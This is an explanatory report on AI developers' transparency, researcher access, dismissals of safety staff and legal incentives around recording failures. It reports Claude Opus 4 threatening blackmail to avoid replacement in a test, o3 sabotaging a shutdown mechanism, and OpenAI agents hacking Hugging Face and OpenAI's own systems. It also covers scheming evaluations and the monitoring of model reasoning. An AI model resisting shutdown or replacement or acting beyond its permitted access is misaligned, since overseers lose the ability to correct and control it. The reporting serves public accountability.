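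Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the model's card as last updated that day, so the card was on time. The same page lists at least nine cards dated 2026, some for small models or models that specialise in audio or images. Google no longer seems to reserve model cards for its flagship. The criticism in 2025 may have contributed to this change, but so may the European rules that began to apply that August.

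A developer can also fail to follow its own written rules. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against deceptive behaviour for any model rated "High" risk that the company uses heavily in its own research. In July, experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted OpenAI had put these safeguards in place properly. Fortune had reported a similar accusation in February.

### The penalty for candour

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card, and one test in it made headlines. The testers gave the model a job at an invented company and access to the company's emails. The emails showed that a newer system was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, and it frequently threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead. They had designed the scenario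 so that the model could only accept its replacement or manipulate someone, so the result doesn't show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

Many headlines left this out. People on social media also attacked Anthropic over another test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical behaviour, and some said the results made them distrust the company. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) feared that other developers would learn to say less.

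Her fear is reasonable, because withholding a system card and publishing an alarming one draw criticism from different people. Mostly specialists complained when OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, while Anthropic's card alarmed people who would never have noticed its absence. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, admitted that those who need this information are "a minority in the world". A developer can also avoid bad headlines by not running the tests that might lead to them.

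Anthropic hoped for the opposite effect. Before the launch and the backlash, its product manager Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that sharing the company's safety standards pressured other developers to improve, which he called a "race to the top".

Neither prediction has clearly come true. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub was online by 14 May, about a week before Anthropic published its card, so the card can't have inspired it. Days after the headlines, the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. Developers gain less from staying silent about a model's behaviour if outsiders can find it themselves.

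Developers may have left out other findings without outsiders knowing, but at least two rivals kept publishing results on deception. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-5 for scheming that summer, and one of the testers, METR, published its own report. xAI's model card for Grok 4 included the model's poor results on lying.

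## Do companies restrict the researchers who find embarrassing things?

Facebook, X and the image generator Midjourney have all acted against outsiders who published embarrassing findings about them, and their reasons weren't always convincing. It is harder to tell how AI companies treat their own researchers. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside investigators work from its offices. Five weeks after the investigators published their report, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they say the company punished them for working with outside safety groups and raising concerns.

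### Researchers outside the company

Most early cases come from social media, where outsiders can find out what an algorithm shows people only by collecting large numbers of posts.

| Case | Embarrassing finding | What the company did | Interval | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and New York University's Ad Observatory | Facebook failed to label some political advertisements (autumn 2020) | Disabled the researchers' accounts (August 2021) | About ten months | Users' privacy |
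| Instagram and AlgorithmWatch | The feed seemed to favour pictures of people showing skin (June 2020) | Warned of "more formal engagement" (May 2021), and the group ended its study | 11 months | Privacy and a ban on automated collection |
| Meta and CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts | Right-wing commentators often had the most popular links on Facebook (2020) | Closed the tool (August 2024) | About four years | A newer tool was more complete |
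| X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate | X left up 99 of 100 hateful posts that the group had reported (June 2023) | Sued the group (July 2023) | Two months | Unauthorised collection of data |
| Midjourney and the artist Reid Southen | The program produced near-copies of film stills (December 2023) | Banned his accounts | Days | None beyond its terms of service |

Facebook had good reason to worry about researchers and privacy. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app had collected data on millions of people without their consent, and in 2019 Facebook paid the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion to settle privacy charges. Within weeks of the Ad Observatory's launch, before most of its findings, Facebook also told the project to stop, so it seems to have objected to the method from the start.

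The Ad Observatory used volunteers, who installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw. When Facebook cited its settlement with the FTC, an official at the agency replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook offered its own archive of political advertisements instead, but the archive was little help for finding advertisements missing from it. Laura Edelson, who led the project, said the ban came hours after she told Facebook that her team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol.

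Facebook had a better privacy argument against AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, because a volunteer's Instagram feed is full of other people's posts. The group said it deleted those posts as soon as they reached its server. Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue. AlgorithmWatch still gave up because it couldn't risk a court case against such a rich company, so no court considered the privacy argument.

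Meta's explanation for closing CrowdTangle was partly true, since the replacement includes data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how many people saw a post. But Meta opened the replacement mainly to academics and non-profit groups, which shut out most of the journalists who had used CrowdTangle to write embarrassing stories. The four-year interval before the closure makes it hard to attribute the closure to any one story.

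X began charging for data in early 2023, with prices for large amounts starting at about $42,000 a month, which few academics could pay. The change came months before the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its finding, so the finding can't have caused it, and X also needed money. X's lawsuit against the group is much clearer evidence of punishment. X complained about how the group had collected data, but it sought damages for the loss of advertisers who had left after reading the group's reports. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and concluded that X was trying to punish its critics for what they had said.

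Midjourney is the only AI developer in the table. Just before Christmas 2023, it added a warning to its terms that users who tried to infringe copyright could face a permanent ban or legal action. A company may reasonably forbid people to make pirated images, but testers have to request such images to find out whether the program will produce them. Southen opened new accounts to continue his tests, and Midjourney banned those too.

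### A safe harbour for testers

In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. Under the legal one, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years. Under the technical one, the developer would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for testing, and would let someone independent, such as a university, help decide who counts as a genuine researcher. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

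OpenAI adopted some of the legal part. According to Longpre's group, the company read a draft and extended its existing promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, although the limits were still unclear. That promise wouldn't have helped someone like Southen, who lost his accounts but wasn't sued. The technical part is difficult for developers because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon sends the same messages as someone who wants the weapon.

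### What OpenAI let METR see

METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, needs access that the public doesn't have and that only the developer can grant. After the July attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, work in its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms.

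OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. On the last visit, it gave them a fuller set of records because they had pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI also chose which questions and dates the investigators could cover. The period ended on 13 July, which left out the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems over the following days. OpenAI also excluded its handling of the attack and its planned repairs, so METR could report on the agents' behaviour but not on how well OpenAI's managers had responded. OpenAI covered some of this in its own 37-page account, which, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), came out the same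 day as METR's. METR hadn't seen that account in advance and couldn't vouch for it.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove anything from METR's report that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property in limiting the public version to 30 such quotations, and METR paraphrased others. METR told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

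METR also admitted that it had held back a little in some of its wording and redactions, because it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in after the next incident. It stood by its conclusions. A developer that controls access may not need to threaten anyone, because evaluators know it can decline to invite them again.

OpenAI's terms varied a lot from one arrangement to the next, even within a few months.

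| Arrangement in 2026 | What the outsiders could use | Control over what they published |
|---|---|---|
| June: METR tests GPT-5.6 Sol | The model and its raw reasoning, through an API | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| July–August: METR and Redwood review OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some staff | A summary only, and the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions on their own |
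| July–August: METR investigates the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | OpenAI could redact, but METR could say whether it mattered |
| November: Apollo Research begins a four-month assessment | Selected models, training data and approved staff | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR (2026) described the June terms in a note attached to its results. The monitoring review was the most secretive arrangement. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings. OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators on site, where they used OpenAI computers that never left the building.

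Some of this caution is reasonable. Companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, and evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR (2026) disclosed in August that an attacker had stolen one of its keys for using public models, after a researcher's home-made program was left open to the internet. Some sensitive model output was also exposed, though METR believed no attacker had seen it. The risk of leaks justifies locked-down computers and the removal of technical details, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's own response to the attack was off limits.

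### The dismissals of October 2026

A dispute over whether people would still be able to check a model's written reasoning led to the dismissals. During the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, co-wrote a similar one inside the company. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

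On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI suspected Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, of passing design secrets to an outside researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

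About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October.

The three researchers each said OpenAI had given them a different explanation. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, so talking to METR was his job. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

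Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean OpenAI thought he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

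Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In a post quoted by the Financial Express, she said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed that access when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive straight away. All three denied sharing confidential information outside the company and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

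In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, they said they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms. The Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, and OpenAI was still working out its procedures during the investigation. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its researchers talk openly with others working on safety. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups.

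OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in their letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone, including these three, for raising concerns or speaking out, and said it forgave mistakes made in good faith. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claim that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It agreed with the letter's recommendations.

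### What is still unknown

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or whether it ever found The Information's source. Greenblatt has denied being the source. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals. The deleted messages don't show whether anyone leaked, since deleting them could have hidden a leak or, as Korbak argued, just been normal security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's position on Wang is especially unclear, because a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

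Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. This pattern is suspicious, but an inquiry into one leak can also uncover separate offences by several people. OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping the details private, which even thezvi, a critical blogger, accepted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

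Protecting trade secrets is a better explanation for the start of the inquiry than embarrassment over Hugging Face. OpenAI opened the inquiry after an article about Astra's design, not after METR's report. It had also dismissed people over alleged leaks long before its agents attacked anyone. In April 2024 it dismissed Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling very advanced AI, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Anthropic, which promised METR much wider access in October 2026, also told its staff not to share model designs.

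However, if Korbak's account is right, a leak inquiry doesn't explain why OpenAI complained to him about METR in particular. The Astra article was also embarrassing, since it suggested that OpenAI had made its model harder to supervise.

The dismissals may have made OpenAI's remaining staff more cautious, whatever the reason for them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be rational for anyone who knew only OpenAI's public statements.

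The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four evaluators that OpenAI announced on 16 November. Its first task is a narrow one. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR had proposed a broader survey and wanted to examine incidents like the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

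The November agreements also limit conversations with staff. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, another of the four, Apollo must involve the company before any serious discussion. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which gives readers some protection but doesn't help if employees are too frightened to speak.

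In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that talking with staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such arrangements, that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

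### Contracts that forbid criticism

A company can also silence researchers before they find anything, by having them sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise their employer that can last after they leave. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He had formally complained about it in September, and said nothing had changed.

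Google responded quickly once the clause was public. Other employees in Britain found it in their own contracts, and dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce it against former employees. By 3 November Google had removed the lifelong ban from contracts for new employees but not from existing contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

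Kirsch signed his agreement two years before the agent attacks, so the clause wasn't a reaction to them. The clause may be partly unenforceable, because British law protects some whistleblowers, but a researcher would have to be confident of that before speaking. One employee, quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, thought an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate people. Staff therefore wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too, so that they wouldn't have to rely on an executive's assurance.

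OpenAI had gone further in 2024, when departing employees had to either promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth more than everything else they owned. The news site Vox revealed this in May, and within about a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it had released them from the promise and wouldn't take their shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said he wanted employees to feel comfortable raising concerns.

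Both companies relaxed their restrictions within two weeks of the criticism. In each case the restriction itself was the embarrassing discovery, so the company could end the bad publicity by dropping it, with little harm to itself and without revealing trade secrets. Wiblin argues that public criticism works on AI companies partly because they fear losing staff, and both restrictions had angered people the companies needed to keep. OpenAI had less to gain from backing down over the 2026 dismissals, since explaining them might have meant discussing Astra's design or admitting that it had treated the three unfairly.

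## Does the fear of lawsuits stop companies from writing failures down?

Fear of lawsuits changes what some companies write about the dangers of their products, and sometimes what they study. The best evidence comes from Meta, whose lawyers advised researchers to cut or change work on teenagers because opponents could use it in court. Meta's staff still wrote down a great deal, and in 2026 their work helped cost the company billions of dollars. Lawyers give similar advice after computer break-ins, but there is little evidence yet about safety testing at AI companies.

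### How a memo becomes evidence

Discovery can require each side to hand over emails, chat messages, slides and other documents going back many years. In the lawsuits over social media and teenagers, Meta agreed to search its files back to 2015, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Discovery Analysis Litigating Platform Design Discussion Draft* (2025).

Suppose an engineer writes that a chatbot encourages self-harm in some long conversations, and that fixing it would delay the launch by a month. If a user later comes to harm, the memo shows that the company knew about the danger and how long fixing it would have delayed the launch. Without the memo, the victim's lawyers may have to prove that the company should have known, which is harder. Proof of knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell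 the engineer to raise the problem by phone. But managers might have delayed the launch after reading the memo, and a phone call leaves no written warning for whoever takes over the chatbot next year.

Attorney-client privilege is an exception to discovery that lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. It exists so that clients can speak frankly and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. The privilege covers the communications but not the facts discussed in them, so a company can't hide a flaw just by copying a lawyer into an email about it. It also doesn't apply if the client used the advice to commit a crime or fraud.

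Business groups openly say that lawyers routinely advise employees on what not to write. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, explains that lawyers warn staff against notes such as "this is negligence" and against presenting one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. It cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. The two groups argue that such advice makes documents more accurate. Sometimes it does, but an engineer told to avoid alarming language may also tone down a correct warning.

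### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to teenagers. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents and then demanded them back, claiming privilege. According to the D.C. Superior Court's October 2025 *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the documents contained messages from November 2022 to July 2023 in which researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers.

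In two of the documents, the lawyers wanted researchers to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development. The lawyers warned that government investigators might use it. Another was about the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits. The last was about a presentation researchers had planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

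Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta couldn't withhold the documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability. She didn't decide whether Meta had done this, but probable cause was enough for the crime-fraud exception. Meta answered that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

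Two Californian courts considered the same documents and disagreed with her.

| When | Court | Could Meta keep the advice private? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | D.C. Superior Court | No | The advice may have obscured Meta's liability |
| 12 January 2026 | Federal court in California | Yes | Versions from before and after the advice still existed |
| 15 January 2026 | State court in Los Angeles | Yes | Nobody had shown that Meta destroyed or concealed evidence |
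| July 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | No | Williams had made no "clear and indisputable" error |

The brief by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice gives the California courts' reasons, and the Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026) reports the appeal. The appeal court's test was hard for Meta to meet, so its decision doesn't mean it would have ruled as Williams did. The Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in June the federal court again refused to apply the exception but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck.

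The courts disagreed about whether Meta's opponents could read the advice, but not about whether the lawyers had given it. Meta didn't dispute the accuracy of the messages before Williams. The messages are researchers' accounts of what lawyers told them, but they include the motive, which outsiders usually have to guess from the timing.

The Los Angeles ruling protects legal advice about what to study, how to describe the results and whether to publish them, as long as the company doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. A company can cancel a study before it starts without destroying any results, because none exist yet.

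### Project Mercury and the trials of 2026

Meta stopped one awkward line of research before most of these lawsuits began. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which measured the effects of giving up Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta ended the work without publishing the results, according to a court filing described in Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025).

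Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That may be true, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and so report that they do. But the filing quotes a researcher who insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

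Project Mercury is weaker evidence about the fear of lawsuits than the lawyers' advice. According to the filing, Meta told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results, which suggests that Meta was at least as worried about its image as about a court case. The public learned of the study only because discovery forced Meta to hand over the documents.

Other internal research did more damage in court. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had failed to warn a young woman of their products' risks and awarded her $6 million. Michigan Public (2026) reported that jurors had seen internal documents about Meta's efforts to attract and keep young users. Half of the award was punitive damages, including $2.1 million against Meta, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). California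 allows punitive damages only for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, so evidence of what a company knew can matter a lot.

A New Mexico jury had decided the day before that Meta broke the state's consumer law 75,000 times, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million. In August a judge found that Meta had also contributed to a public nuisance. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) relies repeatedly on Meta's own work. Tests in June 2019 found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. A May 2020 presentation, "Teen Fundamentals", explained why teenagers' developing brains made them vulnerable. The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm, as Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567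 Million Fund* reported. Meta said it would appeal.

On 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general for up to $17 billion over ten years, while denying the allegations. Its profit in its latest quarter was about $16 billion, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The states' case relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the states in court.

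The New Mexico penalty against Meta was for misleading people, although an executive at another company could conclude from these cases that studying your own product is dangerous. The jury had to count the young people who used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had known. Publishing the research would have made that number smaller. Meta did publish reports on how it enforced its rules, but the judge found that they didn't adequately disclose the risks to young users. An expert had testified that the reports measured the problems Meta detected, not how often the problems occurred.

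Meta got into trouble because what it told the public didn't match what its researchers had found. It could have avoided the mismatch by publishing more research or by doing less, but doing less would have left its users in greater danger.

### Breach investigations without reports

Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to AI incidents, because a company whose systems have failed hires specialists to find out why. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to attacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often run these investigations so that the company can claim legal privilege over the results.

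The lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences. They also restricted direct conversations between the investigators and the client, and limited which of the client's staff could see the findings. Increasingly, they told investigators not to write a final report, because they couldn't rely on privilege to protect it. In 2020, for example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach.

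Schwarcz and his colleagues concluded that these habits can stop a company from learning how to prevent the next attack. A technician who never receives the investigators' recommendations, for example, can't act on them. The habits also keep insurers from finding out which defences work. Interviews can show that these habits exist and why lawyers favour them, but not how many later break-ins a written report would have prevented.

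AI developers could easily adopt the same habits. After an agent escapes from a test, its developer needs to know which safeguard failed, but a full account would also interest anyone planning to sue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the insurance study cited earlier on companies hiding their findings, suggests that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A company would then lose money by not writing the report.

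### What is known about AI companies

There is little public evidence that lawyers have discouraged AI developers from recording safety problems. The most relevant court ruling about AI documents, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* of September 2025, came in a copyright case that authors brought over the training of Meta's models. Meta had blacked out parts of a document as privileged, and the plaintiffs argued that the privilege didn't apply or that the crime-fraud exception did. The judge examined the document privately and rejected the crime-fraud argument. The ruling shows that AI companies also have disputes over privilege, but it has little bearing on safety tests.

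OpenAI's agent incidents suggest that the fear of lawsuits doesn't stop companies from keeping records of failures. If, as California's complaint says, OpenAI could tell state investigators how often it had lost control of its agents, it must have kept records. It also had transcripts of the Hugging Face attack to share with METR. Software produces such transcripts automatically. Legal advice is more likely to affect whether someone writes down what the transcripts mean and who should have prevented the trouble. Developers can also choose how long to keep the transcripts.

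The lack of direct evidence is not very reassuring, because outsiders learned what Meta's lawyers had said only through discovery, about three years after the first message. If AI companies are getting similar advice now, that may take just as long to become public.

### Why a company might keep records anyway

Not knowing about a danger is a poor defence in many lawsuits, because a company can be negligent for failing to run tests that a reasonable company would have run. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in 2025 after their son's suicide, allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI's best answer to a claim like that would be a detailed record of what it tested and why it thought the model was ready.

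Records can also show that a company took a warning seriously. A memo about a flaw looks very different to a jury if the next document is a plan to fix it. The most damaging documents show that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, and a company can avoid those by acting on the warning.

A company can't guarantee secrecy by not writing failures down, because lawyers can question its staff under oath. Eslinger (2025), in *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses*, reported that in December 2025 a federal judge refused to stop a former Meta researcher from sharing information that the company considered privileged. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must also keep the relevant documents it already has, and courts can punish it for destroying them.

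American evidence law removes another reason not to fix a product. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. Without this rule, a developer might hesitate to fix a chatbot in case the fix was used against it in court. The rule has exceptions, such as when the company claims that the repair wasn't feasible. Many courts also apply it to the repair but not to the investigation that led to it, so a developer who can fix a chatbot fairly safely may still worry about writing a memo that explains what was wrong.

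These arguments are strongest for a company that intends to fix the flaws it finds. A written warning is much riskier for a company that expects to leave a flaw unfixed because the fix would cost too much or slow growth.

### Would a privilege for safety audits help?

One proposed remedy is a new legal privilege for safety audits, which would let a company investigate its own failures in writing without having to give the results to people suing it. A 2005 law already gives American hospitals a similar privilege for material they prepare for specialist patient safety organisations, though it doesn't cover patients' medical records.

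The privilege would harm victims most. If a broad version had covered Meta's research, the New Mexico court might never have seen the 2019 tests or "Teen Fundamentals". A company could also label ordinary product research an audit to keep it out of court. The privilege would protect a company equally whether it fixed the problem its audit found or did nothing.

A narrower privilege would protect investigators' opinions and recommendations but leave test results, logs and the dates of warnings open to discovery. Victims could still prove what happened and when the company knew, and an engineer could write "we should have caught this" without giving plaintiffs an admission to use in court. Lawmakers could also withdraw the protection if the company didn't fix a serious flaw within a set time. The privilege would be hardest to apply to reports that mix facts with opinions, as most useful ones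 do.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods favour a similar bargain for cybersecurity. They would keep breach investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, but require companies to disclose specified evidence and analysis. Companies would then no longer have this reason to put lawyers between investigators and the engineers who need the investigators' advice. For AI, an incident reporting law could require companies to make these disclosures to a regulator, which would help it prevent further failures. Victims would also need access to the disclosures.

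The Meta settlement gives an independent auditor wide access to the company's information and lets the auditor take concerns to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The auditor will produce findings even if Meta's lawyers would have advised against writing them down. This arrangement takes no evidence away from victims, but it came only after years of litigation that depended on records Meta's own researchers had made.

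## Have AI companies become less transparent, and are failures the reason?

AI companies disclosed less about their main models in 2025 than in 2024, but the best-known measure exaggerates the decline and provides little evidence that public failures caused it. Google had two of the most ridiculed failures of 2024, yet its score fell only 6 points on a 100-point scale, while the score of the French company Mistral, which had no comparable failure, fell 37. The leading companies disclose the least about how they build their models, which is the information their competitors would find most useful.

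### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they reveal about their most important model. A foundation model is a large model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores companies on 100 questions, with one point for each question answered in enough detail. Thirty-four are about what went into the model, such as training data, human labour and computing power. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its risks and test results. The other 36 are about what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company reports misuse. Two researchers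 score every answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies can then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The index weights every point equally. A company can earn one point for revealing how much water it used to train a model and another for publishing its risk test results at launch, although the second disclosure is far more useful to anyone worried about failures. A company also earns the same credit for publishing bad test results as for publishing good ones.

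The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. (The exact figure for 2025 is 40.69, which the researchers sometimes shorten to 40.)

### How much of the fall is real?

About half of the 17-point fall comes from adding new companies. Of the 13 companies scored in 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time, and they averaged about 22. The nine companies that had also taken part in 2024 averaged 49. Even that isn't perfectly comparable with the 2024 average of 58, because five companies from that year had dropped out.

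The questions changed too. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers rewrote, split or merged old questions to make the other 36. They made several harder on purpose. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it trained the model to have. A few questions became easier, such as one that now asks companies to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data. Still, a company that published as much as before could easily have lost points.

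The researchers also collected the answers differently each time. In 2023 they searched public documents, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions per company. Much of the rise in 2024 therefore happened because the researchers asked companies for information. Only seven companies submitted reports in 2025, half as many as the year before, and the researchers had to compile reports on the other six themselves.

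Mistral was one of those six, so its low score may be due in large part to not filling in the form. But Anthropic didn't fill it in either and lost only 5 points. Refusing to answer the questions is also mildly secretive, even if the reason is innocent. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy.

Some of the decline is certainly real. Meta's score fell by 29 points even though it submitted a report in both years. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, connects changes like this with real changes in practice, such as the lack of a technical report for Llama 4. Even AI21 Labs, an Israeli company with one of the best scores, became less open on some questions. It disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change in the questions can't explain.

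The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still lists the December 2025 paper as the latest edition, so there are no newer results to show whether the decline continued. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that transparency declined in 2025, but it is almost certainly repeating these scores, not measuring transparency separately.

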